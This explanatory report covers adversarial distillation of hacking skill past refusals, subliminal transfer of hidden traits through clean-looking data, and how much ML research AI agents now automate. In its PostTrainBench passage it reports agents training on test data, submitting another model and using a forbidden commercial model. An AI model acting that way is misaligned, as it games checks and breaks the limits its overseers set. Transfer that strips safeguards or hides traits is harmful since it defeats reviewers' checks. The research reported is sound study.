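DeepSeek publishes R1's reasoning, but many companies show users only a summary. Whether hiding the rest protects their models depends on how much a student can learn from what users can see. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study that examined this question for hacking skills.

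OpenAI began every run with the same pretrained student. One version trained on what a user normally sees of the teacher's work, which is its final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. Another had the teacher's exact reasoning traces. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), a Spanish news report, the teacher's work came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI wanted to know whether training on this harmless work would also teach the student skills an attacker could use.

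After fine-tuning, the student with exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then gave both versions further reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO reports that the student with exact traces then led only at the largest inference budget tested (the compute it could spend on a task) and trailed at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* is more favourable to the traces, reporting that their advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets". Neither account gives the scores.

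One possible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough tokens to finish. Reinforcement learning may also let the other student develop its own way of reasoning and depend less on the teacher's. OpenAI still takes the results as a sign that hiding traces can limit the transfer of hacking skills. That seems fair for a group that stops after fine-tuning, but one that also uses reinforcement learning afterwards would lose less from hidden traces, and might lose nothing at small inference budgets.

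The study measured what exact traces add to visible output, so it does not show that visible output is safe to release. Its design also suggests a weakness in refusals, because a teacher that refuses every request to attack a computer may still pass on useful skills through ordinary programming work, which it has no reason to refuse.

### What a distillation run costs

The following example is illustrative and uses round numbers. Suppose someone trains a 32-billion-parameter student on 800,000 samples of 8,000 tokens each, or 6.4 billion tokens in total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

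$$6 \times (32\times10^{9}) \times (6.4\times10^{9}) \approx 1.2\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is about 1/80,000 of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold some laws use to identify the largest training projects. Going through the data three times, as DeepSeek sometimes did, would still use only about 1/27,000 of that threshold.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training, one pass | A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $2 an hour | About 850 chip-hours, or $1,700 |
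| Training, three passes | The same | About 2,600 chip-hours, or $5,100 |
| Teacher's text, cheap model | $2 per million tokens | $12,800 |
| Teacher's text, expensive model | $10 per million tokens | $64,000 |

The teacher's text costs more than the training in this example. DeepSeek, which ran its own teacher, put the cost of creating its fine-tuning data at $10,000. Bengio and colleagues' figure for fine-tuning V3 probably comes from that estimate. DeepSeek put the cost of the main training runs that turned V3's base model into R1 and its forerunner, R1-Zero, at $284,000.

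A run like s1 costs even less. Its training took about seven chip-hours, or $14 at the same rent. Its 1,000 traces would cost $80 at the higher price if each were 8,000 tokens long. But Muennighoff and colleagues first collected 59,000 traces, which would cost about $4,700 at the same length and price.

The largest omission from these sums is the cost of pretraining the student. Pretraining it on 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as the distillation run, and cost about $2.7 million at the rates in the table. Someone who downloads an open model pays none of this, so the low figures cover only the cost of adding a skill to an already capable model. The example also leaves out the teacher's training, discarded answers, failed runs, staff and the compute needed to use the finished student.

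### Which safeguards get left behind

Some safeguards run outside the model. DeepSeek's service checks each user's message against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to a second model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. In DeepSeek's test of 1,120 questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without this system and 8.5% with it. Training on R1's answers cannot give a student this system, and a downloaded copy of R1 doesn't include it either. DeepSeek advises anyone offering the model to the public to build similar controls.

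Other safeguards are behaviours that a developer trains into the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon. A student can learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but a collection of solved programming problems probably contains few or none. Fine-tuning may also weaken safeguards the student already had. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu (2025) found that training an assistant on new knowledge degraded behaviour it had learned earlier, although on-policy distillation could restore it.

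OpenAI treats unauthorised distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a student could acquire a teacher's skill in biology or hacking and help with requests the teacher would have refused. People who want a model without safeguards would see this as an advantage. A company distilling its own model could lose safeguards by accident, so it needs to test the student even if it has already tested the teacher thoroughly.

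Unwanted behaviour can also fail to transfer from teacher to student. Yu and colleagues compared DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to 76 questions on topics sensitive in China with its answers to matched questions on other topics. It scored 45 points higher for censorship on the sensitive ones. Their student models learned financial reasoning from it but were no more censored than the American model they started from.

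### Traits that pass through unrelated data

But a student can sometimes learn things that its training examples are not about. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nature published their paper in April 2026.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They ask it to do something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the results. Then they ask the student about animals. If it now prefers cats, the trait has passed to it through the unrelated data.

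*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which reuses Cloud and colleagues' code, shows how researchers guard against two other explanations for a student's change in preferences. A filter removes answers that refer to the trait openly or subtly, in case the teacher mentioned the animal. Because fine-tuning on any numbers might change a model's preferences, a control student trains in the same way on answers from a teacher without the instruction, so that only the trait differs. The experiments cover favourite animals, actors and politicians in three families of open models, and use continuations of chess games as an alternative to numbers.

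*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) extends the test to 30 traits and measures how a teacher with one trait affects all the others in a student. Related traits tend to transfer together, and similar groupings appear across models and kinds of data. A developer who checks a student only for the trait it knows about could therefore miss related changes.

Subliminal learning appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model. A plausible reason is that such models represent things in much the same way, so training the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites evidence that the change in a student's preferences closely resembles the effect of a steering vector, a fixed adjustment added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour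 in one direction. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise treats subliminal learning as a drift along one internal direction.

Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must come from the same model for traits to transfer. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says the effect does not occur when they come from different models. But newer work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* found that traits can transfer between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a similar result for ordinary language. It also cites the suggestion that Cloud and colleagues' attempts across models mostly failed because they used numbers.

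The effect is also fragile. Some researchers find it only with low-rank training, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. One group regards subliminal learning as an artefact of that method, while another sees the same observation as a clue to how subliminal learning works. Most of the experiments use simple preferences and deliberately biased teachers, and *Cross-Trait Transfer* leaves closed frontier models to future work. There is therefore good evidence that hidden transfer can happen, but much less evidence about how often it happens in commercial training.

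If this transfer does happen there, a company that distils its own models is most at risk, because its teachers and students often start from the same original model. A teacher with a harmful tendency could pass it to its successor through data that looks clean to every reviewer. Someone who trains an open model on a competitor's answers usually starts from a different original model, which makes transfer less likely. Yu and colleagues' students showed no censorship, which is consistent with this, although their financial training data also gave them little opportunity to learn it.

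Repeated distillation could make a trait build up or fade. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* follows traits through several generations of models and measures how far each student's internal activity has moved in the teachers' direction. This measurement could reveal a trait that no longer shows in the student's answers.

Methods for catching subliminal learning are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes ways to find the suspect part of an otherwise harmless dataset. It also describes a technique that compares students trained on different datasets to keep a trait out of the final answers. This technique works only if a minority of the datasets carry the trait, and it does not stop individual students from learning it.

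## How much machine-learning research can AI systems do?

Distillation passes on skills that some model already has, so a developer that wants to go beyond the best existing model has to do research. By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and could carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person. People still chose what to work on and decided which results to trust. Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are measuring their own products. Anthropic also had a reason to impress investors, since it was planning to sell shares to the public in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

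### The stages of research

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Epoch modelled its list on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. O\*NET's own tasks are too broad. One of them, for computer research scientists, is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch's list has more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they appear. Epoch split a task if AI would plausibly take over one part of it much sooner than another.

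It then rated how far current AI systems automate each task:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for instance with looking things up, without changing how people work |
| 2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
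| 4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch calls these ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks wouldn't cover.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

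Anthropic used Epoch's scale for its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rated its own work using internal records, including Slack, Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, Raj writes in *AI is now building AI*, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

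At least 64% of the work was therefore at level 3, where AI does large chunks under close direction. This was still the usual way of working in August. Even at level 4, a person sets the task and approves the result, so the headline figure does not mean Claude did a quarter of Anthropic's research by itself.

The index probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. A task counts in full towards the 26% once Claude completes most of it, but not at all if Claude only does large chunks of it. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a moderate improvement could have moved them all above it within six months. The records may also cover some kinds of work better than others. Code and experiment logs are fully written down, but if two researchers decide over lunch to drop a project, there may be no record of it.

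Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the index that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year. A few months of ratings on a new and subjective scale are weak support for such a precise forecast.

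### Writing code

Writing code is the part of machine-learning research where AI has advanced the most. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its attribution system has gaps and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

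In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Many of its staff believe Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree.

Claude also needs less correction than it used to. On the most open-ended programming tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the Claude being judged had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction.

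As Claude writes more code, engineers spend more of their time checking it. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and it now also has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. The company tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Finding the rest would presumably still have required a person or better tests.

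### Running experiments

Running an experiment on a large model means keeping thousands of chips busy, watching for failures and fixing whatever breaks. Agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

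OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now ask each other for technical help less often, and that one team has stopped holding the sessions where it helped colleagues troubleshoot their experiments. The average researcher who runs experiments ran more of them in August 2026 than in any other month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Some of that increase may be due to OpenAI's computing capacity, which also grew significantly over the period.

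In a standard test of one part of this work, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

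The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have already spent years removing waste from the code that trains large models, so the result doesn't mean Claude can make Anthropic's real training runs 52 times faster. Anthropic advises readers to compare models with each other and with the human instead of relying on the absolute figure. That comparison shows that Claude is now far better than a skilled person at this task, which has a fixed goal and quick, automatic feedback.

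### Designing experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents designed the experiments as well. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. Anthropic scored them by how much of a gap they closed:

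$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers who worked on the problem for about a week recovered 23% of the gap between the two, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, those results would correspond to scores of 64.6% and 79.4%.

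The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, though, while two people working normal hours for a week would put in around 80 between them. The agents also used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the agents may have found methods that suited the test setup better than the general problem. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment, which makes this the best published example of AI systems doing the middle stages of research without help.

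### Choosing ideas and judging results

AI does much less of the deciding about what to study. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced into Epoch's phases and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share, even though agents were doing more of every kind of research task than in January. The amount of text is a rough guide at best, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

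Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement on a smaller scale. It found 129 moments in real research sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

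The researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases, which made the choices easier to improve on. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models made the better suggestion only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, a model that scored 64% and 20% would make the better suggestion about 42% of the time. The real figure depends on how often researchers choose badly. The improvement between November and April is still informative, because both models were tested on the same decisions.

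There is less evidence on how well AI systems interpret results. Agents can already summarise an experiment or find out why a run failed, but Anthropic says people are still better at knowing which results to trust, choosing problems and recognising dead ends. It also argues that this gap may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, while major new ideas arrive years apart. If so, a model with poor judgement could still do much of the work of improving models, provided that people kept giving it sensible directions.

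### OpenAI's "research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's own data show how much direction the intern needs. The company used an AI agent to review its researchers' sessions, judge whether each task had succeeded, and estimate how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 80% of tasks of this length, they would complete fewer than 40% without help,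 and probably an even smaller share of tasks lasting several days.

The reviewing agent could only judge tasks with a known outcome, and OpenAI left out sessions where the result was uncertain. That probably excludes much open-ended research, where it may take months to learn whether an idea was good. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, whereas OpenAI reports a rise. This disagreement is at least a reason not to rely heavily on one company's success rates.

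OpenAI also reported that, by mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. As eWeek points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends the night solving the problem.

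### Why well-scoped tasks overstate research ability

Early tests of AI systems as researchers gave each model a defined problem and a score to improve. RE-Bench, one of the best known, used problems on which most human experts could make progress within eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. CORE-Bench gave models the code and data behind a published paper and asked them to reproduce its results. Anthropic reports that models' success rate on CORE-Bench rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later.

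People do much of the research before a model starts a task like this. They choose a question that has an answer, collect the data, build a working environment and decide what counts as success. Epoch contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success. A model that does very well at the fine-tuning might still do badly at the coordination.

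Mistakes also build up over a long project. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and nobody corrects it, it will get ten steps in a row right only about 35% of the time. A programming mistake often crashes the program, which alerts the agent. But an experiment that measures the wrong thing still produces a number, and the agent may base later experiments on that number.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave the agents questions from two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can complete every practical step of a project and still not produce research that experts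 on the question will accept.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion in the most thorough outside assessment of a company's own research. It had access to Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026 and interviewed about 15 key staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is mainly about the overall pace of progress, but staff also told METR how they used AI. Most of the benefit came from AI assisting human researchers, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't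 yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. A more serious limitation of its report is that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see.

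### Why self-reported speed-ups mislead

Companies often ask their researchers how much faster AI makes them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model were estimating in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express.

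METR had good reason to be wary of these answers, because it had run an experiment in 2025 that compared developers' impressions of their speed with measured times. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes the trial. METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each supplied a list of real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. For the AI tasks, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they recorded their screens as they worked.

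The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, but it slowed them down by 19%, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes took 119. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the researchers couldn't tell from the study why the developers' impressions were so far off.

The 19% slowdown in 2025 is weak evidence of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers now, because the models were much weaker than those of late 2026 and the developers were working on code they already knew very well. The developers' mistaken impressions are harder to dismiss, since better models don't obviously make people better at judging how long a task would have taken without them. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR pointed to its earlier research on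 how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the October Slack polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into answering them. Anthropic also expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff estimated.

Even an accurate estimate of how long a person would have needed can mislead if nobody would otherwise have done the work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would very probably not have paid someone to spend four years on them, so counting them as four years of saved labour would exaggerate what the company gained. In its March poll, Anthropic tried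 to avoid this problem by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

A speed-up in one activity also shrinks when it is averaged over a whole job. If a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, the week's work takes 64% as long as before:

$$0.6 + \frac{0.4}{10} = 0.64$$

That is an overall speed-up of about 1.6x. A researcher who thinks mainly of the coding when answering a poll could honestly report 10x.

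Whether AI already does "much" of the research depends partly on how far staff overestimate their productivity gains from AI. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold at the point where losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the technical staff. Someone who produces four times as much with AI would lose three quarters of their output without it, so the March poll, taken literally, puts Anthropic's research teams past that threshold. If the true gain was 1.5x, they would lose only a third of their output and would not meet the threshold.

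## Can AI systems train better models by themselves?

AI agents are good at well-defined engineering tasks, such as training a small model to do better on a particular test. In experiments published in 2026, agents did this within hours on a single chip, and another system spent eight days improving the code of a research agent. It is still unclear whether an improved system is also better at making the next improvement. One team tested this directly and got an inconclusive result.

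### Sampling, checking and training

The simplest way for a model to improve itself is self-distillation, in which the same model is both teacher and student. A model that copied its own ordinary answers would learn almost nothing, so the developer must make the teacher better than the student, usually by using more computation on each problem. The model writes many answers, a verifier (a program or another model that checks them) rejects those that fail its check, and the developer trains the model on the rest. The next version should then need fewer attempts to solve similar problems.

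Suppose a model solves a certain type of maths problem 10% of the time, and the developer has 1,000 such problems. With 20 attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one correct answer is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The developer therefore gets about 2,000 correct answers, covering about 880 of the problems. Suppose training on them raises the pass rate to 40%. The new version then has almost the same chance of solving a problem in four attempts, since 1 − 0.6⁴ is about 0.87, and uses a fifth of the computation.

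So far the model has only become quicker at problems it could already solve with enough attempts. It can improve further if the training also helps with harder problems. If the first version solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it would have only a 2% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. If training raised the pass rate to 5%, that chance would rise to 64%, and the second round could collect answers that the first round almost always missed. Whether this happens depends on how well skills carry over from easier problems to harder ones.

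The example assumes a perfect verifier. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. If p is the pass rate, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

With f at 5%, 20 attempts give the following results on average:

| Pass rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
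| 40% | 8 | 0.6 | 93% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.99 | 17% |

The same verifier gives good training data on easy problems and mostly wrong data on the hardest ones, where the model has the most to learn. Some wrong examples do little harm, as the s1 experiment suggested, but mistakes the verifier misses are more dangerous in a loop, because training makes the model more likely to repeat them and the verifier will accept them again.

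Developers may already be using versions of this loop at scale. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls it plausible that models which reason at length are already producing better training data for their successors.

### Where the loop comes from

The best-known success of this kind is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure then used the network to explore many possible continuations, and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. After these games, training adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the result of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger. AlphaZero started from random play and eventually beat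 a champion program in each of the three games.

Board games suit the loop unusually well because they have two advantages that most research lacks. The rules determine who has won, so the verifier is never wrong, and a player that competes against itself always has an opponent of the right strength.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar loop, called iterated distillation and amplification, for tasks without a clear winner. In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to several copies of an AI assistant, and combines the answers. The person and the assistants together should do better than one assistant. In the distillation step, the developer trains a new assistant to give the combined answer directly. The person then uses copies of the new assistant in the next round.

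Christiano proposed a way to train very capable systems while keeping human judgement in every round. His method works only if people can split hard questions into manageable parts and small errors don't build up from round to round. If developers replace the person with an automatic check, the loop becomes faster and cheaper but loses the human judgement he wanted to keep.

### Improving the tools, the model or its successor

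"Self-improvement" can refer to changes of very different sizes. The smallest is a change to an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and search procedures around the model. This requires no training because the model's weights stay the same. Post-training changes the weights, and training a successor from scratch also requires pretraining, which costs much more.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 recent papers by what the system improves and who checks the improvement. In nearly all of them, the system improves against a fixed outside standard while people audit the results. Very few papers describe a system that also rewrites its own definition of "better" without human review. The survey couldn't include unpublished work inside AI companies, where the most advanced self-improvement loops probably are.

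### Agents that post-train small models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small pretrained model, a test to improve on, internet access and 10 hours on one H100 chip. The agents received no starter code or training data. They could use any method except training on the test questions or submitting a different model. The experiment covered four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

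The scores below are weighted averages across all 28 combinations. The score for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from a later version of the benchmark, as listed in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

| What took the tests | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base models without further training | 7.5 |
| Models trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Models trained by Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
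| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1 |
| Models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Models trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1 |

Agents have improved quickly at this task, but the low starting score makes their early gains look larger than they were. The base models often failed because they put their answers in the wrong format, and a few worked examples raised their score to 18.1% without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents could reach about 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought agents would probably need distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods to approach 50%.

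The newest agents have therefore only just reached the harder part. A later version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for its best agent. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.5% on one of the four base models, compared with 44.8% for the official version of that base model.

Some agents beat the official versions on single tests. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google was training a general assistant, while the agent was training for that one test. The experiment measured each model only on the test its agent had targeted and stopped after one round, so it gives no evidence that the gains carried over to other tasks or helped with further training.

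Nearly all the agents relied on ordinary fine-tuning and spent their effort choosing data and adjusting settings. Only agents based on Claude tried reinforcement learning, and always after fine-tuning. The agents applied known methods competently, which can still produce a large gain when the starting model is poor.

Rank and colleagues also report that some agents trained on test data, submitted someone else's finished model, or generated training data with a commercial model after being told not to. The last is a small case of distillation without permission. The agent's assigned goal was only to raise a score, so unauthorised distillation does not require an AI system that is trying to escape control.

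### Models that learn to train other models

Gao and colleagues combined the two routes more deliberately by distilling the skill of post-training. They turned datasets from research papers and an evaluation platform into 281 practice tasks, and had frontier agents work on them for up to five hours at a time. They kept the records of 324 sessions in which the agent had worked sensibly and the model it trained had improved, and fine-tuned two smaller Qwen models on them.

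After fine-tuning, the larger student, with 35 billion parameters, scored 30.0% on PostTrainBench, up from 13.1%, and the smaller one, with 9 billion, scored 16.5%, up from 7.7%. In the same setup, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.4%. The larger student also became more reliable, completing at least one training run in all 28 combinations, compared with 15 before fine-tuning.

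So a fairly small open model can learn much of this research skill from a few hundred examples, if the examples are good. On a shorter version of the benchmark, with its own scoring scale, the student scored 53.3 when Gao and colleagues checked both the agents' behaviour and their results. It scored 30.7 when they checked only the behaviour, and 26.1 when they checked only the results. An agent can get an improvement by luck or with a poor method, and a student that copies that session may learn the poor method.

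The student did badly on AIME, a hard mathematics test, and scored zero on it in the shorter benchmark. Its practice tasks included many hard math problems, but the frontier agents rarely made progress on them, so few of those sessions passed the filters. The worked example has the same problem when the pass rate is close to zero, because there is almost nothing correct to learn from.

Agents sometimes choose to use distillation on their own. In Gao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used a larger model as a teacher in 10 runs and GLM-5.2 did so in two, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. PostTrainBench allows agents to use another model that runs locally. Six of DeepSeek's 10 distillation runs were for creative writing or health advice, where a program can't simply check the answer and a stronger model's examples are especially useful.

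*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, tested a similar idea on machine-learning competitions. Each task is to write a program that learns from a dataset and makes predictions, and human competitors' results determine which scores would have earned a medal. The researchers built 5,758 practice tasks, leaving out competitions that overlapped with the test. They then used fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning, to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write, improve, debug and combine these programs.

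The trained model had 12 hours per task on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with its memory capped at 12 gigabytes. Using the same search software, the trained model had a medal average of 60.6%, compared with 39.4% for the original model. Better search software raised the trained model's average to 71.2%, above GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The same kind of training raised a second Qwen model's average from 34.9% to 53.0%, so the improvement isn't limited to one base model.

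Some of the improvement carried over to NatureBench Lite, a separate set of tasks. The trained model matched the best known results on 70% of them, compared with 50% for the original model using the same software, or harness. Changing the harness while keeping the model fixed raised the figure from 20% to 50%, so an agent's harness can matter at least as much as its training.

Neither project had a model train its own successor. Gao and colleagues explicitly left that for later work, and *Frontis-MA1* presents its model as a first step towards it. The programs Frontis-MA1 writes for competitions mostly train specialised predictors, which are very different from a new version of a 35-billion-parameter language model.

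### A research agent that rewrites its own code

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could improve its harness while the underlying models stayed the same. They all work for Weco AI, which sells a related research agent. In their system, AIDE², an outer agent proposes a change to the code of an inner agent, which then works on machine-learning, programming and agent-design tasks within a fixed budget. The system keeps the change only if the inner agent beats the best previous score on data it hasn't seen.

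In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 changes, and seven were accepted. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two further runs produced only two and four accepted changes.

The accepted changes seem like ones a good engineer would try. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the improved agent kept several approaches going and switched when progress stalled. The improved agent also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary. On some tasks this made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter, which left money for more attempts.

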